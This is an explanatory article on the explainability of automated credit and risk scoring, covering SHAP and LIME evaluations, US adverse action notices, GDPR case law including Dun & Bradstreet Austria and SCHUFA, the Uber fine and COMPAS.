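Blattner and Spiess tested whether explanation tools could identify the inputs behind a refusal. They worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, with funding from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures. They trained several models on American credit records from 2009 to 2017. One was a logistic regression, a fairly simple model that added up 44 weighted inputs. The complex models, a neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), could draw on 652 inputs. The extra complexity improved predictions. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost would rate the defaulter as riskier about 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

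The researchers selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies then named four inputs that had driven each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four versions of free tools. Six of the nine sets of answers came from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and three came from LIME.

Because nobody knew the true reasons, Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely resembled the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should have refused most of them as well. In the second, they improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They repeated both tests with randomly chosen inputs.

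| Result | Best SHAP method | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes approved, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Refusals reversed by improving the four inputs, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusals reversed by improving the four inputs, logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Inputs that two sets of answers shared, complex models | 1.8 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 | |
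| Inputs that two sets of answers shared, logistic regression | 2.4 of 4 | 1.1 of 4 | |

For complex models, LIME did little better than chance, and one set of LIME answers did worse, with 42% of lookalikes approved. How a lender uses a tool also matters. The best SHAP answers listed the inputs that had raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. Two other sets of SHAP answers ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so a list of reasons for refusing someone could include a factor that had helped them. With the worse of these two sets, the complex models approved 24% of the lookalikes.

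The first test is easy to pass, because people who are alike on four inputs are usually alike on many related ones, so an input could pass without having much influence on the model. The second test is better at detecting such inputs, and the researchers also compared each named input with the one most closely correlated with it. In complex models, improving the inputs named by the best SHAP method always lowered the predicted risk more than improving the correlated ones. For inputs named by LIME, this happened only 56% of the time.

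Even the best tools often disagreed. Two applicants with identical files, refused by the same complex model, could get different reasons if their lenders used different tools. Some of the disagreement was between similar inputs, and grouping the inputs by type raised the overlap among the best SHAP answers from 1.8 to about 2.3.

Companies also tried to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they proposed an average of 8 changes per person, which worked for 80% of applicants. For the neural network, they proposed an average of 137 changes, which worked for only 27%. Of those changes, 43% were outside the range the researchers had observed over a year. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes involved none of the inputs that the same company had given as reasons for refusal.

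FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) expresses "cautious optimism" about such tools. That seems fair for the best SHAP method, which clearly found inputs related to the refusals. But the tests could only compare tools with each other and with simple benchmarks, so they could not prove that any list was the true one. The data provider had also hidden the descriptions of some inputs, so the researchers could not test the translation into reason codes or measure the accuracy of the text applicants would read.

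### Who can check a notice

A requirement to give a short list of reasons is much easier to enforce than a general right to an explanation. A regulator can quickly tell whether a notice was late, gave no reasons or cited only internal policy. Lenders know what to produce, and the same format works for every kind of model. But applicants learn nothing about how much each factor counted or how the factors combined. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that the lender need not state how or why an input contributed to the refusal, but adds that notices are part of a wider framework for dealing with inaccurate data.

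How well a notice helps an applicant spot an error can depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose again that the bank has entered a stranger's late payments in the applicant's file. If the bank compares the applicant with people who barely passed, "payment history" comes first on the notice, and someone who has always paid on time will suspect a mistake. If it compares the applicant with everyone and gives two reasons, the notice will list only income and length of credit history. The Fair Credit Reporting Act offers some protection by requiring the bank to disclose that it used a credit report. The applicant can then check the report and dispute the late payments.

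Applicants can therefore check the facts behind a reason but not whether it was a principal reason, because they have neither the model nor the averages. Regulators can check this. The CFPB shares enforcement with state attorneys general and other federal agencies, and banking regulators have exclusive authority over banks and credit unions with assets of $10 billion or less. Lenders must also keep records of applications, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

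For a points table, an examiner could recalculate the applicant's score and the shortfalls against the lender's chosen average, then compare them with the notice. Because the commentary allows two averages, the examiner could not object to either list in the example. They could object to a notice that put length of credit history first, since it does not rank first under either average.

Checking a complex model takes more work. The examiner would need the model and the explanation tool, and could run tests like those of Blattner and Spiess on a sample of refusals. Such tests could expose a tool that does no better than random choice, but they could not confirm every reason on an individual notice. Applicants can also sue, and a court can order the lender to produce its records. But an applicant would first need grounds for suspicion, and a false reason that seems plausible would not provide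 them.

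## The Austrian credit score and the European right to an explanation

In Europe the duty to explain automated decisions comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers many kinds of decisions, from credit scores to job applications. It requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", rather than the list of principal reasons that American law requires. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR's wording entitles people to an explanation of the decision in their own case.

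| Provision | When it applies | What a person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When a company collects someone's data, or soon after it obtains the data from elsewhere | Notice of automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences |
| Article 15 | Whenever the person asks | The same information, and a copy of the data |
| Article 22 | When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, and the chance to state a view and contest the decision |
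| Recital 71 | In the same cases as Article 22 | The safeguards in Article 22, and "an explanation of the decision reached" |

Article 22 permits such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.

Only recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 1989 that a recital cannot itself be a legal rule. A company could therefore argue that it had to let people contest a decision but did not have to explain it.

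### The argument over the recital

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. People could then ask which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. Their legal argument was short, and Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, point out that its basis changed from recital 71 in the first version of the paper to Articles 13 and 14 in a later one.

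Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) gave the best-known reply in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They found evidence in the drafting history that lawmakers had deliberately left the right out of Article 22. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to an explanation in the article itself. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested putting it in the recital instead, and the final text followed the Council.

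They also distinguished between explaining how a system works and explaining a specific decision. Before it decides, the bank in the invented example can tell applicants that it adds up points for three factors and lends to anyone with at least 600. It can tell this applicant that they received 180, 220 and 150 points only after it decides. Companies have to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they decide, so it can cover only how the system works. People can invoke Article 15 after a decision, but it uses the same words, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that it required no more than the other two articles. They called this a "right to be informed", and accepted that courts might one day read a stronger right into Article 22.

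Europe's data protection authorities gave this narrow reading some support in 2018, when their guidance suggested that companies describe the factors they use and the weight of each "on an aggregate level". *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the guidance's example of a refused loan, the lender explains that credit scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions", which would tell an applicant nothing new about the refusal.

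Selbst and Powles thought both sides had neglected the words "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that this phrase creates a right to explanation, whether or not anyone calls it that. Under their proposed practical test, information is meaningful if it enables people to do something, such as contest the decision or judge whether they have a discrimination claim.

They also thought that the line between a system and its decisions was hard to draw. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so someone with a complete account of the model and a person's data could work out the decision. This is clearly true of the points table but helps less with a neural network, and neither side thought the GDPR required a complete account. A partial account can describe a system without explaining a particular refusal. Selbst and Powles themselves wrote that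 a bare list of inputs might help people find errors but was "not much of an explanation".

They predicted that the first company to defend a case under these articles would cite the title of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's paper. Meanwhile, France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into their national laws.

### Counterfactuals as a way around the dispute

Wachter and Mittelstadt favoured explanations and, with Russell, proposed the counterfactual explanation partly because they thought the law gave people so little. The three wanted companies to provide counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where Article 22 did not apply because a person had some part in the decision. Companies could do this without revealing how their models worked, which would remove their main objection.

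In their definition, a model *f* turns a person's data *x* into a score *f(x)*. A counterfactual is a second set of data *x′*, ideally as close to *x* as possible, for which *f(x′)* is the score the person wanted. Which data is closest depends on how one measures distance, for instance on whether £5,000 of extra income is a bigger change than another year of credit history. Wachter and colleagues did not settle on one measure, and thought the right choice would depend on the case.

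They took the idea from the philosophy of knowledge. Suppose someone trusts an acquaintance who is a Capricorn, but would not if the acquaintance had a different star sign. The star sign explains the trust, although it is no reason to trust anybody. In the same way, a counterfactual can correctly describe what a lender's model responds to even if the model predicts repayment wrongly.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

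The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to make or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated credit assessment had found that CK could not afford it. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells them.

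CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it did not have to disclose more. It had given CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not enable CK to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The court found that the company had broken Article 15, or had at least failed to justify withholding the information.

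That decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out what the company should disclose.

By then the court had noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, showed very good credit, while in the actual profiling she had been rated not creditworthy, even for €10 a month. If both were accurate, they could hardly have come from the same calculation, so Dun & Bradstreet's explanation probably did not explain the refusal.

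"Equal weighting" would have been a poor explanation even if it had been true. It describes factors and their aggregate weight, much like the information the authorities' guidance suggested providing, but CK could not have learned from it which facts about her counted against her.

### What it would take to check the score

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The right-hand column shows how each item could help.

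| Item on the expert's list | What CK could do with it |
|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as date of birth, address and sex | Look for errors in the data |
| The mathematical formula behind the score | See how the factors combine |
| The value the company gave her for each factor | Recalculate her own score |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages | Check that the company gave her the right values |
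| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Test whether the company really used that rule |

CK needs the last item, even though she could recalculate her score from the other four, because a false rule can produce a correct score. Suppose a score is a weighted average of two ratings, one for age and one for address, and a person rates 50 on both. The score is 50 whether the company weights the two equally or gives address 90% of the weight. Someone who rates 20 for age and 80 for address would score 50 under equal weighting but 74 under the other rule. Only results for other people can reveal which rule the company applies.

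CK would need those other people's scores and some information about them, but the GDPR protects their data too. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether companies could disclose such data under pseudonyms, or only to an authority or court that would do the checking. It also asked what made information "meaningful" and how far trade secrets could limit disclosure.

### What the Court of Justice decided

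In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice answered the question that had divided scholars. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The Court used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, not as a rule in its own right. It reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons.

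Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right about the status of recitals, but the Court of Justice did not limit Article 15 to the general workings of a system. Its reasoning is closer to that of Selbst and Powles, who also found the right to an explanation in the words "meaningful information" and linked it to contesting decisions. Like them, the Court noted that the word for "meaningful" differs between language versions, from "useful" in Dutch to "significant" in Spanish.

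A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, even if the calculation is complex. The CFPB had taken much the same view of American lenders in its 2022 circular.

Under the Court of Justice's judgment, sending only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court's expert had listed the formula among the things CK would need to check the company's account, whereas the Court of Justice was considering what she would need to understand it. The judgment does not rule out publishing the formula alongside a plain explanation, which would serve both purposes.

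The Court of Justice also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation in which the company told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual, although the judgment does not use the word. Such an explanation would help CK only in part. If she learned that she would have passed with a different address, she would be unlikely to move for a phone contract, but she would know that her address had counted against her and could object to that. She would not know how much it had counted, or whether a different age would have had the same effect.

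Under the ruling, if the Vienna court found that Dun & Bradstreet had never given CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she was entitled to it. If the result of the actual profiling differed from the one obtained by "equal weighting", the company had to explain the difference.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls this a welcome first step but notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how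 agencies weight their data.

### Whether CK can check the explanation

The Vienna court had also asked, in question 3(a), whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can determine whether the decision "was actually based on the information provided". It warned that companies could otherwise give incorrect information, and the right would be "meaningless and useless".

The Court of Justice merged the question with two others and restated all three as whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Under its answer, the explanation must describe the calculation the company actually performed, but the company does not have to give CK the means to verify that it does. The judgment does address verification of the personal data themselves, which Article 15 guarantees separately. CK can therefore check whether the company has her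 correct date of birth, but not whether it used the date as it claims.

This may be a reasonable division of labour. Few people could test a scoring formula, and a right to test it would expose other people's data. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, and their staff have a legal duty of secrecy. An authority that obtained the formula and a sample of scores could run the expert's test on behalf of everyone the company had scored. It could check a counterfactual even more easily, by changing the stated input and running the model again.

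But the judgment does not expressly require authorities to run such tests. Under the ruling, they receive disputed information so that they can decide how much of it a person may see. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court should check the information's accuracy, but the ruling leaves this open. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains, the national court must decide the case itself, so the judges in Vienna were left to specify what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose.

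As with American refusal notices, someone also has to suspect an error first. CK had good reason to, because the operator had refused her a cheap phone contract and a company then told her that her credit was very good. If the company had given her a low score with the same statement about equal weighting, the score would have seemed consistent with the refusal, whether or not the statement was true.

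### What legal experts made of the tools

The judgment requires explanations that people can understand and use to contest a decision. State and colleagues asked legal experts whether existing tools can produce them. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts acted as legal advisers to a bank that refuses credit on the basis of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The researchers had trained the model on credit data from southern Germany, and it was right about 82% of the time. Every expert saw a chart of which inputs mattered most across all applicants, made with SHAP, the method that Blattner and Spiess had found most reliable in its best version. Each also saw two of three explanations of a single refusal: a SHAP chart for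 that applicant, two counterfactuals from the tool DiCE, or a pair of rules from the tool LORE, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Gives enough of the reasons? | Helps the customer contest the decision? | Helps to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all applicants | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one applicant | No, by a small majority | Evenly divided | Clearly not |
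| DiCE | Divided | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | No | No or unsure | Divided |

DiCE did best on contesting decisions, which slightly supports the suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. However, most of the experts who saw its counterfactuals thought an average consumer would not understand them. One thought they would please a customer who wanted to reapply, but found it hard to see how they could help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Several experts had trouble with the charts, and one suspected that the general SHAP chart was misleading.

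The researchers showed each expert one correct refusal and one mistaken one, in which the customer was not a high risk. The experts assessed the explanations almost identically in both cases. This fits Freiesleben and colleagues' argument that such tools are poor at revealing whether a decision was wrong.

The results on trade secrets were more encouraging. In the questionnaire, the experts did not indicate that any of the explanations would conflict with the bank's interests, although some of those interviewed later saw conflicts. A company that cites secrecy to withhold even this much information may therefore have a weak case.

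The table records the informed opinions of nine respondents, only four of whom assessed LORE, so it cannot support general conclusions. State and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also assumed that the explanations were true to the model and examined only whether lawyers found them useful. That assumption was in doubt in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on the ride-hailing company Uber for breaking these rules. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, describes it as the second-largest penalty ever issued under European privacy law.

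Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low, and permanently blocked drivers whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had broken Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions and had not given drivers the information about those decisions that Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

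Both violations are easier to prove than a false explanation. An authority can check a company's records and ask its staff whether anyone reviewed a decision, and it can read the notices that drivers received, without having to reconstruct why the software blocked a particular driver. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, emphasized that a person should have looked at these decisions first.

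Human review can also take a decision outside the rules on explanation, because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company might employ someone to approve whatever the software recommends and then argue that it owes people no account of the logic. Selbst and Powles cite draft guidance from the data protection authorities meant to prevent this, which says that the review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice narrowed another gap in 2023 in a case about the German company SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

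### A broader right for borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, goes further for loan applicants. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the duty to explain under Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. A lender therefore cannot avoid this duty by having an employee make the final decision.

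The consumer can ask for human intervention and for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also state their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The right to an explanation is in an article this time, so the argument about recital 71 cannot arise again. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will add a further right to explanation for some high-risk systems.

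Unlike a regulation such as the GDPR, a directive takes effect through national laws. In Austria, CK's home country, the new Consumer Credit Act 2026 implements the directive, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). According to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, the new rules in Germany cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers. But an ordinary phone contract is usually not a credit agreement, so a customer in CK's position would probably still have to rely on the GDPR.

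For the refused applicant in the invented example, the right to a review may help more than the explanation. If the bank had recorded a stranger's late payments in the applicant's file, an employee who opened the file and asked about them could find the mistake without understanding the model. The review is less useful if the data are correct but the applicant doubts the stated reasons. The bank would then be checking its own explanation, and an employee who did not understand the network could do little more than reread the same tool's output.

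## Germany's SCHUFA score: replacing a model instead of explaining it

SCHUFA, a private company and Germany's largest credit reference agency, replaced its credit scores in March 2026 with a points total that people can add up themselves. It had previously defended the secrecy of its calculation in court for more than a decade. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Germans regularly face a credit check when they open a current account or take out a mobile phone contract.

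The old scores were percentages that estimated how likely a person was to pay. SCHUFA calculated them by comparing a person with groups of people who had similar data in the past (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). It used about 250 criteria, sorted into types such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year and length of credit history. Companies received scores tailored to their purpose, while SCHUFA calculated a separate "base score" to inform consumers, so a person and their bank could be looking at different numbers. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the formula was a trade secret and that SCHUFA did not have to reveal how it weighted the data.

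### When a score is a decision

The case that weakened SCHUFA's position began when a woman failed to get a loan because of a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for her data and received only the score and general information about the calculation, according to Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers*. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that the lender made the decision. On that view, neither the GDPR's rules on automated decisions nor the duty to explain the logic involved applied to SCHUFA.

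The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA, which could describe the calculation, would owe nobody an explanation, and the lender would owe one for a calculation it had not made and usually could not describe. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the earlier situation to ping-pong, with banks sending customers to SCHUFA and SCHUFA sending them back.

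Under this test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the lender does with it. The same score could be a decision at a shop that automatically refuses anyone below a threshold, but only one piece of evidence at a bank whose staff study the whole application. A refused customer cannot see how the lender used the score.

German courts disagreed about how much the customer had to prove. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for an agency's services relies heavily on the score, unless someone shows otherwise. Several appeal courts required more proof from the customer. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (September 2026), Janal complained that most German civil courts had carried on as before. Janal also pointed out that private agencies in France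 may not collect data on consumers at all.

### The rulings of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice took up the question in four cases, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. In the leading case, a man received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023. It listed every score that SCHUFA had sent to companies about him over the previous twelve months, with a rating in plus or minus signs for each type of data. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the probabilities SCHUFA sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. The letter did not explain why. The man could see which types of data SCHUFA had rated badly, but not what was wrong with them or how much each type counted.

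A regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an explanation of the calculation. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden partly sided with him and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most. SCHUFA appealed, and on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice allowed the appeals in all four cases and sent the cases back to the Dresden court.

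SCHUFA won at the Federal Court of Justice because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether a score had actually harmed the claimant. The Federal Court agreed that calculating a score is an automated decision, but held that SCHUFA has to explain the calculation only if a company relied decisively on the score when deciding about a contract.

The judges then made this condition much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. The judges expressly departed from the stricter standards of six appeal courts. They also rejected the objection that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives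 the score in practice.

If the duty applies, the 2023 letters were not enough. The court's view of what SCHUFA owes is as follows.

| What a claimant might want | Whether SCHUFA has to provide it |
|---|---|
| The criteria behind the rating of each type of data | Yes |
| How SCHUFA weighed the types of data against each other | Yes |
| An explanation of obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores | Yes |
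| The mathematical formula, or every step of the calculation | No |
| Evidence that the scoring model is scientifically sound | No, because the GDPR does not cover this |

SCHUFA had objected that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. Following the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the judges rejected this as a blanket defence and held that a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests. Consumers had no prospect of such a weighing after the 2014 judgment. But Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, notes that the judges in Dresden still have to decide how detailed the explanation must be.

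The claimants also have to rewrite two of their requests, because the Federal Court of Justice found them too vague. One was for the criteria that influence a score "most strongly". That ranking depends on which comparison is chosen, as it does in American refusal notices. The other request was for the informative value of the score.

SCHUFA may not have to explain the base score, which it says it sends only to the person concerned. If the Dresden court confirms this, no company can have relied on the score. The man in the leading case, whose base score was 20.22%, might then get an explanation of a score that a bank received about him, but not of his base score.

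SCHUFA celebrated the outcome in a press release, according to Hubrig. Hubrig welcomes the court's presumption that the score was the cause when a contract falls through right after SCHUFA sends it, and calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. But people who only want to know how SCHUFA weighs their data have no right to find out until they have lost a loan or a flat. Hubrig thinks this reduces a right of self-determination to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

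This is a serious drawback because someone planning to buy a home needs the information before applying for a mortgage. They can still ask for a copy of their data at any time and might find a stranger's unpaid bill in it, but they could not insist on knowing how much the bill would count toward their score.

### Twelve criteria and a total

By the time of the rulings, SCHUFA was already replacing the scores in dispute. It launched the new score on 17 March 2026. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* describes this as one of the most significant changes to German consumer credit scoring in recent years. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points a consumer receives on twelve criteria. Banks, phone companies and shops see the same score as the consumer.

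SCHUFA gives two main reasons for the change. Consumer behaviour had changed since it developed the previous scores in 2016, with more small loans and more use of comparison websites, and people wanted transparency and control over their data. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) also lists outside pressure from criticism of black-box scoring, the EU Court's rulings and the draft of a German law on scoring. That law, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect in November 2026.

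The following example uses invented points to show how such a score works. A woman with 700 points moves house, and nothing else changes.

| Criterion | Points before the move | Points after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 60 | 15 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 45 | 45 |
| Recent credit enquiries by companies | 30 | 30 |
| Nine other criteria together | 565 | 565 |
| Total | 700 | 655 |

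She can see that the move lowered her score by 45 points. Because the points add up, she does not need a tool such as SHAP to divide the loss among the criteria, and the loss would have been the same whatever her other points were. She can also work out for herself the counterfactual that she would still have 700 points if she had stayed.

People can check this kind of score in ways that were impossible with the 2023 letters. The woman can compare her total with the one her bank received. Two people who have lived at their addresses for the same length of time can compare their points for that criterion, and if the points differ, SCHUFA has either made a mistake or applied an undisclosed rule. The expert in the Austrian case had wanted other people's scores for the same purpose. With a points table, a few friends can run a small version of that test without asking SCHUFA for anyone's data.

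### What the points do not explain

A readable score still leaves people wondering why SCHUFA chose these criteria and weights. vzbv collected complaints about this from German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. The advisers wrote detailed accounts of especially striking cases, so the report illustrates what upset people but cannot show how common the problems were.

One consumer asked what their home had to do with their finances. Others objected that they lost points for switching to a cheaper provider, or that counting the age of a person's oldest credit card disadvantaged people who had never needed one. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated the normal circumstances of young people as risks. Another person had more than €300,000 in liquid assets, no debts and a score of 695. SCHUFA does not collect data on income or assets, so the €300,000 could not have improved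 the score.

These people knew enough about the criteria to object to them. Their complaints are mostly about justification, and they fit what Selbst and Barocas observed about models that are easy to read but make no intuitive sense. SCHUFA might be able to answer with statistics showing, for example, that people who have recently moved default more often than others with similar records. But under the October rulings, the GDPR does not entitle anyone to evidence that a scoring model is sound.

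Several people complained that they could not find out why their rating had dropped, and some received only general replies from SCHUFA or none. Part of the confusion probably came from the change of system, since SCHUFA had warned that the old and new scores were not directly comparable. A clear table is also of limited use to someone who cannot get a wrong entry corrected. One person wanted to correct the recorded age of an address, but SCHUFA would do so only if they provided an official certificate, which cost money.

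The switch from percentages to points also removed some information. SCHUFA considers points clearer, and they are easier to add up. But a percentage is a prediction that someone can test, since about 97 of every 100 people with a score of 97% should pay. Nobody can test a score of 695 this way unless SCHUFA also states how often people with that score default.

Consumers also can't tell from the score what a lender will do with it. The woman whose score fell from 700 to 655 can still buy on invoice from a shop that requires 650 points, but no longer from one that requires 680. A bank might combine the score with her income and lend to her anyway. According to vzbv, one question still open under the new German law is how consumers can find out what effect a score had on whether they got a loan or a phone contract.

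### COMPAS and the case for simple models

SCHUFA did roughly what Rudin recommends, which is to replace a black box instead of explaining it. In the 2019 version of the argument, Rudin proposes banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

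Rudin expects such alternatives to exist because many different models usually predict about equally well from the same data. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. The claim applies mainly to data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of missed payments, and less to raw pixels in a photograph. Finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert knowledge.

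The main example is COMPAS, a secret tool that a defendant challenged in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for the judge included COMPAS bar charts that rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge referred to them before sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that nobody could check the score's accuracy while the developer, Northpointe, kept the weights secret, and that COMPAS should not have taken gender into account.

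The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and the public record of past offences, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. However, it barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges about the scores' limitations, including the secrecy of the weights. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and that the lawyers could answer few of the court's questions.

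Loomis was therefore in much the same position as CK in Austria, who could verify her date of birth but not how it affected her credit assessment. A defendant could confirm every answer on the form without knowing which ones had raised the risk scores.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how much accuracy COMPAS's secret calculation added. They checked predictions against two-year rearrest records for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right for 65.4% of them. A simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was right for 66.8%, and a more flexible model with seven inputs did no better. People recruited online also judged short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants, and their pooled answers were right 67% of the time.

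Dressel and Farid had written that COMPAS could use up to 137 inputs. Northpointe, by then renamed Equivant, replied that it used only six to predict risk and that the other questions served purposes such as identifying what help an offender needed. If so, fewer of the typing errors that worried Rudin would affect the risk score. But the model was secret, so outsiders could not check even how many inputs it used.

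By contrast, anyone can read the three rules that Rudin offers as an alternative. They predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A young man can see that his sex counts against him and argue that it should not. In Loomis's case, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS took gender into account.

### Where complex models predict better

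COMPAS is a convenient example for Rudin because nobody predicts rearrest very well. If the best methods are right about two-thirds of the time, switching to a simple model sacrifices little accuracy. Lenders have better data, and the evidence on credit is less favourable to simple models. In Blattner and Spiess's tests, complex models predicted default better than logistic regression, but they also had access to many more inputs, so some of the difference may have come from the additional data.

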